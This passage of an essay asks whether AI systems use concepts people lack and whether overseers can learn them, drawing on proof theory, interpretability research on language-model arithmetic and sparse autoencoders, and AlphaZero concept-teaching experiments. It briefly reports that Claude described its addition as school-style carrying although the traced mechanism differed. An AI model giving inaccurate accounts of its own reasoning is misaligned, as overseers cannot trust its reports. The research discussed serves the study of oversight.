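Statman and Orevkov chose their theorems to make the gap as large as possible, and it may be much smaller for ordinary theorems. A proof that repeats a piece of reasoning can be shortened by proving that piece once and reusing it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of this possible reduction real proofs achieve. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of it, while proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics achieved 31%. Among proofs that use no automated routines, the figures were 86% and 55%. The AI-written proofs also contained many intermediate claims that did nothing to shorten them. Removing such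 claims would have shortened 40% of the AI-written proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

So a system can be extremely good at proving theorems and still organise its proofs less compactly than people do. Perhaps a machine that writes quickly has little need for short proofs. The comparison slightly favours people, since many of them have tidied Mathlib so that others can build on it. A finished proof may also be a poor guide to the concepts a model used internally to find it.

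### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Lemmas save steps within one system, but moving to a stronger system can save even more. Kurt Gödel announced this in 1936, using a hierarchy of theories of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic, also called Peano arithmetic, deals only with whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic also deals with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic with sets of those sets, and so on. Choose any function g that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows. Then there are infinitely many statements that both a theory and the next one up can prove, but for which

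k > g(l)

where k is the length of the shortest proof in the lower theory and l is the length of the shortest proof in the higher one.

One such statement is "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols". (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) If a shorter proof existed, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also disprove it by exhibiting that proof, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking that no shorter string is a proof, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols. Second-order arithmetic can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can prove the sentence with the short argument above.

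Harvey Friedman later found examples more natural than a sentence about its own proofs, including a statement about sequences of branching diagrams. The statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but any proof in Peano arithmetic has a length of at least a stack of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

Gödel never supplied a proof of his theorem. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, explains that Gödel measured length in steps, while the first proofs by others, from 1952 on, measured it in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in arithmetic with the usual addition and multiplication. It shows that the higher theory can prove every statement in certain families within some fixed number of steps, while the number needed in the lower theory has no upper limit.

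When a higher theory has shorter proofs, the savings may come from bolder assumptions rather than better concepts, because a higher theory usually also proves things the lower one cannot. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) gives a cleaner case. ACA₀, a weak second-order theory that adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, proves exactly the same statements about numbers, but its proofs can be vastly shorter. Talking about sets makes some of those results feasible to reach.

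### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example with five short premises. In ordinary number notation, they are:

1. F(n, 1) = 2
2. F(1, x + 1) = F(1, x) + 2
3. F(n + 1, x + 1) = F(n, F(n + 1, x))
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion that F(5, 5) has property D looks obvious, since premises 4 and 5 imply that every whole number has it. The difficulty is the size of F(5, 5). F(1, x) is 2x, F(2, x) is 2^x, and F(3, x) is an exponential stack of x 2s. F(4, 4) is already a stack of 65,536 2s, and F(5, 5) is much bigger.

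Someone limited to first-order logic can reason that 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on until they reach the conclusion. Boolos proved that any such derivation in a standard textbook system contains at least F(4, 4) symbols. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's remark that no conceivable creature or device could ever write all of it down.

Second-order logic can also generalise over properties, and in it the proof takes about a page. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D. N contains 1, hence also 2, 3, 4 and 5. To prove that F(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are, one shows that this holds for x = 1, and that if it holds for some x, it also holds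 for x + 1. So F(5, 5) is in N and has D, which one can prove without calculating its value. Ketland divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verifies quickly.

A first-order reasoner can express both the premises and the conclusion. The concept of N, together with the assumption that such a set exists, makes the proof feasible. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, point out that ordinary lemmas would not help the first-order reasoner, because the lemma needed generalises over all properties. However, Boolos's bound depends on using only the five premises. A first-order reasoner who added axioms about sets could define N and would also get a short proof.

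Adding a definition can let an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, solve a problem it otherwise could not. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of several provers that work in higher-order logic on Boolos's problem. None could solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of F(x, y) lying in the smallest inductive set, several provers found a short proof, including all the lemmas. A single definition combining the two also worked, and with it one prover finished in a few milliseconds.

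The definition that made this difference is two lines long, and a mathematics student can learn it in an afternoon. A concept can therefore bring an enormous gain in productivity without being hard to learn. Concepts threaten oversight only when they bring such a gain and are also hard to learn.

In Boolos's example, people have the more productive scheme. We easily see that the conclusion follows, and he took this as strong evidence that our thinking does not work like a standard first-order system. Ketland (2005) adds more everyday cases. For example, if a hundred people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Non-mathematicians find this obvious. Ketland estimates that deriving it in pure first-order logic, without mentioning numbers or sets, would probably take more than 10^8 symbols, which is over seven months of reading at five symbols a second.

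### What people can hold in mind

The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that the person remembers as one. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to someone who has heard of the agency and three to someone who hasn't. Chunks let people think about more items at once, much as definitions let a proof use one term in place of a longer description.

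Practice can make chunks much larger. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 200 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers tested him with letters, he could repeat only about six. Practice had given him a large stock of chunks for digits but had apparently not enlarged his working memory.

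The limit of four therefore applies to how many things a person can relate at once, and puts little restriction on how large each one can be. A mathematician can compare four ideas that would each fill a library if written out in full. If a machine's concept combines four ideas she already has, she should be able to understand it. A concept that combined forty ideas, and made no sense with any of them left out, would be much harder. She could write all forty down, but she could not keep them in mind together. Nobody knows whether useful concepts like that exist. The entries in Mathlib may stay the same length at every depth partly because people had to be able to read them, and a machine with a larger working memory would not have that reason to keep its definitions short.

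Even if every concept is easy, learning a lot of them takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine's plan depends on 10,000 new concepts, each defined using earlier ones, and that a person can learn one an hour. Learning them all would take her 10,000 hours, or five working years of 2,000 hours each. If the machine adds 1,000 concepts a year, she needs ten years to catch up, and if it adds 2,000 or more, she never catches up.

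The time needed to learn the concepts also depends on how they build on one another. If the 10,000 concepts form a hundred separate stacks of a hundred, a hundred people can each learn one stack in a few weeks. If they form a single stack, nobody can start the five-thousandth before learning the 4,999 below it. Mathlib has at most 60 layers, which suggests that human mathematics is wider than it is deep, although a concept on the sixtieth layer may depend on far more than sixty others.

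People also skip layers. An engineer may use a theorem about integrals without having studied measure theory, because she trusts the mathematicians who proved it. An overseer could likewise learn only the main properties of a machine's concepts, but she would then need some other way to confirm that the concepts have those properties.

### Understanding as compression

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks that the feeling of understanding comes from compression. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he describes an understandable theory as one small enough to run in your head. Newton's gravity is an example, since one force explains both the moon's orbit and the apple's fall. A theory too big for anyone's head might predict just as well, but it would not feel like understanding. Zador suggests that an AI proof mathematicians cannot yet follow may be the mathematical equivalent of such a theory.

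How small a theory is depends on the concepts that the person already has. A standard result about description lengths makes this precise. If two languages can each express any computation, then for everything x that they describe,

length of x in the first ≤ length of x in the second + c

where c is the length of a dictionary that translates the second language into the first. The same dictionary works for every x, so theorists usually treat c as a small fixed cost. For a human overseer c might be the 10,000 hours.

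A short theory can also be impossible to run. Boolos's first three premises define F(5, 5) exactly, in three lines, but no computer will ever print its digits. A theory must be quick to apply, as well as short, for a person to use it in their head.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, makes the stronger claim that some strategies cannot be broken into steps small enough for humans to understand. Li postulates a bound, B, on the complexity of any single step of thought, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the step. Understanding a strategy means dividing it into steps that each fall below one's own B. A superintelligence would have a far higher B than people do. If its strategy were "algorithmically irreducible", we could not divide it into steps below our B, so we could check that it worked but never know why.

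The physics behind B doesn't support this. Li derives the bound from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A 200-gigabyte model is 1.6 × 10^12 bits, so by that standard a person could take in about four billion such models every second. The real limits on human thought are evidently much tighter, and energy does not explain them.

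Li also assumes that irreducible strategies exist, without identifying one. Li's evidence is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. If they could come to see what the move achieved, it is a better example of an unfamiliar idea than of one that can't be explained. Since Li assumes that all reasoning is computation, every strategy does break down into steps small enough for a human to follow, namely the computer's additions and comparisons. But following them would bring no more understanding than Searle's man gets from his rule-books.

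In every sufficiently strong system of reasoning, including any that a superintelligence might use, some provable statements have no short proof. If each provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some computable g(n), a program could decide what is provable by trying every string up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. A machine could not find those enormous proofs either. Any plan it produces comes from a computation that finished, but that computation may be far too long for a person to retrace.

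## Do today's AI systems use concepts that people lack?

Researchers can search a trained network for the patterns it relies on and try to match them with human concepts. So far, the language models they have examined appear to use surprisingly familiar concepts, while some image models rely on features that people cannot see.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives good examples of a model using concepts familiar to people. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same features (representations that researchers treat as units of meaning) for smallness and oppositeness became active. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. In another test, the researchers asked for the capital of the state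 containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model reached its answer using something that functioned as the concept of Texas.

### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth has a theory of why this should happen, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict the system's distant effects. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you only need to know how far it has turned to predict how the rest of the gearbox will move. Wentworth proposes that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

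Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when two minds' concepts are certain to overlap. Alice and Bob each predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a hidden quantity, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The two parts might be distant regions of gas in a sealed container, and Alice's hidden quantity might be the temperature. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each hidden quantity accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

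P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For the gas, this means that once you know the temperature, examining one region tells you nothing more about the other. Alice's quantity is a "natural latent" if she could also work it out from either part alone:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A thermometer in either region would give Alice the same reading. The theorem then guarantees that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever hidden quantity Bob has chosen. Anything that can be learned from each region alone is common to both, and Bob's quantity has to account for everything they have in common. Without the second condition, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden quantity, and Λ_A might not be a function of it.

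Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always match. On average, seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

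This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find human concepts inside an AI. If Alice is a person and Bob is the AI, Alice could in principle calculate the temperature from whatever Bob tracks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that she can understand the rest of what he tracks. Bob could record every molecule in one region and still satisfy the theorem.

To guarantee that a person's concepts contain the AI's, we have to swap the roles, so that the AI's quantity must be natural and the person's must already account for everything the two parts have in common. The person's quantity fails to do this exactly where the AI has noticed a connection that people have missed. A superintelligence would presumably also make better predictions than people, so the first assumption would hold only for the parts of the world that people already predict equally well. Even where the guarantee holds, it is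 only a guarantee that a function from one quantity to the other exists, and that function may be impossible to calculate in practice. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some systems have no natural latent.

Wentworth accepts that a mind can lack some natural abstractions. In the discussion under his post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he gives the example of a tribe on a tropical island that has no concept of snow because it never needs one. He claims that natural abstractions have gaps between them, so two people who both have an intuitive idea of snow won't have slightly different ones. One commenter pointed out that some ancient cultures lacked the number zero, and that we might be in the same position with respect to an AI's concepts. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars.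 Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes used one that did not exist. The anthropologists misread the navigators despite having the same kind of brain, so a shared environment is not enough to make concepts easy to recognise.

The hypothesis probably works better for some subjects than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that we have replaced many of the ancient Greeks' concepts in physics but kept their concept of a dog. It expects a very capable AI to recognise dogs by much the same features as we do, but to invent new concepts in mathematics, physics and specialised fields. Those are also the fields where people would most want an AI's help, and so would most need to check its plans.

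### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures.

To test this, researchers give a language model a set of captions and a vision model the matching pictures. Each model turns each item into a long list of numbers that locates it in a space. A global measure of agreement compares the overall arrangement of the points in the two spaces. A local measure compares only which items are near each other. For example, researchers can list the ten nearest neighbours of a picture and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption, then count how many items appear on both lists.

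Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent global convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Bigger models use longer lists of numbers, which raise scores on global measures even when the two models being compared have nothing in common. Bigger models also have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, there are more chances of getting a high score by chance.

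To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that a photograph of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog, and measured agreement again. They did this many times to find τ, the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. They then rescaled the real score, s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a raw score of 0.6 and a τ of 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

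Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before calibration, a standard global measure of similarity between the models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. There is therefore little evidence that more capable models agree more about the overall arrangement of things, but they do agree more about which things are alike. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

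The figure of 0.85 describes how steadily agreement rises with ability, and two models could follow that trend while agreeing little. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues reported was 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, but it still allows for large differences between the models.

Researchers also disagree about what such scores can show. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the different standards of agreement in a lattice, ordered by how demanding they are. They conclude that the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement by the most demanding standard, while the evidence for it, the overlap between neighbours, meets only one of the weaker standards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity cannot settle what a representation is about. Suppose a pattern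 activates for horses and also for cows in poor light. It might represent horses and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent a category that covers both. Two models that share the pattern could get an excellent score in either case.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two separately trained models could arrive at the same distinction even if no human has a concept for it. Image classifiers have already done something close to this.

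### Features that people cannot see

In 2019, experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers respond to real features that people don't perceive. The researchers started with small photographs in ten categories. They altered each one too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an existing classifier put it in a different category, chosen at random. They then labelled each photograph with its new category, so that a dog might be labelled "cat". Most of the labels in the new collection therefore looked wrong to a person.

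Next, they trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained in the normal way. The collection contained hardly any correctly labelled cats, so the new network must have learned to recognise cats mainly from the alterations.

Networks with different designs also tended to make the same mistakes on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled collection were generally the ones its alterations fooled most easily. So different networks relied on some of the same features, which people did not use.

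Later work complicated both parts of this result. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a classifier but from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some of these errors do not reflect useful features. In 2023, Google researchers showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Human vision may therefore respond weakly to some of these features, though people cannot point them out or say what they are.

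In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They wanted to predict risk factors for heart disease, but the network also learned to tell a patient's sex. Given photographs from a random man and a random woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for over a century without knowing that they differed between men and women.

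Other researchers then tried to find out which features of the eye the network had used. Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) trained a similar model on 84,743 photographs. In a separate hospital sample, it identified the person's sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision. This suggested that the fovea was one source of information. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues (2020) studied 112 healthy eyes, measuring features that doctors already had names for, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels. Given one man's eye and one woman's, they could use the combined measurements to tell which was which about 78% of the time.

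The two percentages come from very different groups of patients, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much remains unexplained. But much of what looked like an alien ability seems to consist of small differences in familiar quantities that nobody had thought to combine. The pattern was new to people, who have since learned some of it. The cat features are a better candidate for a concept that people lack, because the most exact description anyone can give of them is still largely a formula over pixels.

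### Do better models see less like people?

Models do not necessarily perceive more like people as they improve, so we can't rely on improvement alone to close these gaps. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) compared 84 image networks with records of which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. The more accurate networks tended to match people less closely. However, when the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, the networks matched people more closely and also became more accurate, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

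Models that learn from language as well as pictures seem to sort objects more like people do. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked such models, and text-only ones, to pick the odd one out of three objects, collecting 4.7 million judgments across 1,854 objects. They summarised the judgments with 66 dimensions that people could mostly interpret and that resembled those behind human judgments.

*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compared five network designs with people on memory tasks. Each design had one version that received abstract symbols and another that received more realistic visual input. The symbolic versions were more accurate, at 93% to 99%, but the visual versions followed the pattern of human responses more closely on every feature tested. Above a certain size, one visual network became more accurate without becoming more humanlike, and another became less humanlike as it grew.

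These networks are far smaller than current language models, and the tasks are narrow. Still, the results suggest that whether a network uses human concepts depends at least as much on what it learns from as on how good it is. Training on human writing favours human categories, but its influence may weaken if developers rely more on training that rewards a model only for correct answers.

### How language models add

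Arithmetic is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because people understand it well enough to tell when a language model does it differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The models had learned to add by predicting text, without anyone programming a method into them.

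Inside each model, the representation of a number a was close to a combination of a itself and the values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T works like a clock with T hours. On a ten-hour clock, 36 and 59 point to 6 and 9. If you start at 6 and move forward 9 hours, you arrive at 5, the last digit of the answer. A two-hour clock shows that the answer is odd, and a hundred-hour clock points to 95. The hundred-hour clock would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But the model's internal numbers are noisy, so the smaller clocks presumably help it get the last digit right.

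Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the state for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.34 units. Inserting only the clock-and-line approximation of that state raised the score by 7.21, while a polynomial approximation with as many terms raised it by 3.09. They could not find the exact step that turns two sets of clock positions into one. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the clocks captured less of what the model used than a general statistical summary did.

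Anthropic found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is around 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

Models reuse this machinery for other subjects. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a model that works with months by adding their numbers on several clocks at once. To find the month eight months after June, it would add 6 and 8 using clocks of two, five and ten hours, among others, and get 14, which corresponds to February. A person would probably have expected it to use a twelve-hour clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) similarly reports that Llama uses base-ten addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

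These methods are strange, but they use concepts that schoolchildren know, such as odd numbers, last digits and rough estimates. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about mermaids, which are easy to understand because people already have the concepts of a human and a fish. A new method may take some explaining, but it can be explained quickly in familiar terms. In the sense that matters for oversight, a concept is new if it can't be explained that way. By this test, researchers have found no new concepts in how models do addition.

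The clocks may reflect human habits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that had learned from ordinary text. They found the same periods when they counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text, probably because people write in base ten and like round numbers.

Fu and colleagues also warn that evidence of convergence can mislead, because two networks can show the same pattern when only one has arranged the information in a usable way. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from each network's representation of it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most language models. It did no better than chance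 on an LSTM, an older design, even though the ten-hour pattern was stronger there.

Researchers can describe this kind of mechanism very precisely once they know what to look for. *Assign and Add* (2026) predicted that the neurons in a small trained network would receive the sum of two cosine waves, one for each number, and found an almost perfect match. But the prediction depended on someone having already thought of the mechanism in terms of clocks.

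### Searching with human labels

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers find familiar concepts largely because they search for them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect some property in a model's internal numbers. Training a probe to detect deception requires examples that somebody has already labelled as deceptive or honest. Another method compares parts of an image network with a fixed list of visual concepts, and a third starts from a written description of a personality trait. These methods can find concepts that researchers already have, but they reveal little about any others the model may use.

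They call this a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens if the universe has so much room for them. A network has room for a vast number of possible representations, yet nearly all the ones researchers report look familiar. The comparison is a little unfair, since training on human text gives a reason to expect familiar concepts. But a search for human concepts can't show that there are no others. The best way to test for others is to use methods that don't begin with human labels.

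*Asking without Telling* (2020) was an early study of this question in two language models of the time, BERT and ELMo. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about language, but made it first sort the examples into subclasses of its own. Some subclasses matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others went beyond the linguists' labels, including a division between large and small numbers. This division was a discovery about the models, but the concept is familiar to people.

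The best-known method today is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features for the model under study. It rebuilds each internal state x as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is an entry, each f measures how strongly that entry is active, and most of the f's are zero. The training uses no human labels, so it could in principle pick out a concept that nobody has had.

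Afterwards, however, a person or another AI reads the passages that make an entry most active and suggests a name for it. Researchers often judge a dictionary by how many of its entries make sense to them. An entry with no obvious theme might be a poorly learned feature or a concept that people lack, and researchers can easily set it aside in either case. A convincing name can also mislead. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which dictionary entries matched understandable properties of the text but had little effect on what the model did.

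### The part that nobody has explained

Another problem is that the error term can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million entries. These left up to 35% of the variation in the internal states the team studied unexplained. That year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's internal states with the dictionary's reconstructions, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

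Some of the concepts missing from the dictionaries are certainly ordinary human ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, so it must have represented them somewhere, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

The remainder also seems to contain a good deal of regular structure that the dictionaries miss. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the internal state. The missed structure could consist of rare familiar concepts, familiar concepts in a form that the method handles badly, or unfamiliar concepts, and nobody yet knows in what proportions.

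Tracing how features affect one another has the same limitation. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Strange concepts seem least likely to turn up in prompts this simple. People can already answer questions about Dallas and the opposite of "small" perfectly well, so a better way of thinking about them would do little to improve a model's answers.

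Most of the language models in these studies are also far weaker than the best current ones. GPT-J, the subject of the most detailed account of addition, dates from 2021. Finding familiar concepts in such models is good evidence that models learn human concepts from human text, but much weaker evidence about which concepts a model would use on a problem that no person can solve.

A more telling test would require a system that clearly outperforms people, a concept taken from that system, and experts who could try to learn the concept. Researchers have had all three with the chess program AlphaZero.

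## Can people learn an AI's new concepts?

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human chess concepts in its network must have come from self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the network contains such concepts. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes to predict facts about each position from the network's internal numbers. Some of these facts were scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with handwritten formulas for ideas such as king safety. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

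The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part. Most became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to fit the piece values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, watched games between early versions before seeing any of these results. He thought that the program had first learned what the pieces were worth and later how to keep its king safe, which matched the probes. These results are better evidence for natural abstractions than language models can give, because language models learn from human writing.

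The match was incomplete. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network for a while, then harder again as AlphaZero got stronger. When the researchers broke down the network's later layers without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns they found. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts were up to 85% detectable in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to its playing strength. Some of that drop may occur because the network discards information it has already used. Once it has taken account of a well-placed knight, for example, it no longer needs to represent that fact, because it only has to output a move. Still, the later layers were the obvious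 place to look for any concepts AlphaZero had that people lack.

### Extracting a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network's internal state for concepts without using human labels. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, you multiply each number in v by the matching number in the network's internal state, z, and add up the results, which is written v · z.

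AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each starting position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had explored and rated lower. They reasoned that if a concept lay behind the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present at each step of that plan:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's state at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ is its state at the same step of a worse one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. They did not have to guess beforehand what the concept was about. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

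This produced far too many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. The researchers first tested whether each candidate could be taught. They found other positions that fitted it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A student trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

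They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each v from patterns in human games, and again from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many patterns they used. That removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. But the test compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely gets a chance to appear in one. So a high score makes it likely, but not certain, that a concept is new to people.

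### Four grandmasters

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting, and a strong one also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong standard as a test of scientific discoveries made by AI. Scientists taught by the AI should be able to solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before.

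Schut and colleagues tried a chess version on four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, but with no explanation in words and no indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

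| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Been Kim, one of the researchers, pointed out in a 2023 talk on the project, *Alignment and Interpretability*, that coaches can spend weeks or months teaching players this good one new thing.

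One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster made a natural move, bringing a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop further up the board, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance left Black's king a little exposed. White could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, even without an immediate checkmate. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

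A chess player can follow each step of that in familiar terms, but would find it much harder to say what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept, one of which involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and say their description may miss part of it. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. People can evidently learn part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone can define it.

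The evidence that people can learn an AI's new concepts is thin. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if you treat each concept as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.32. With that larger error, the gain is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

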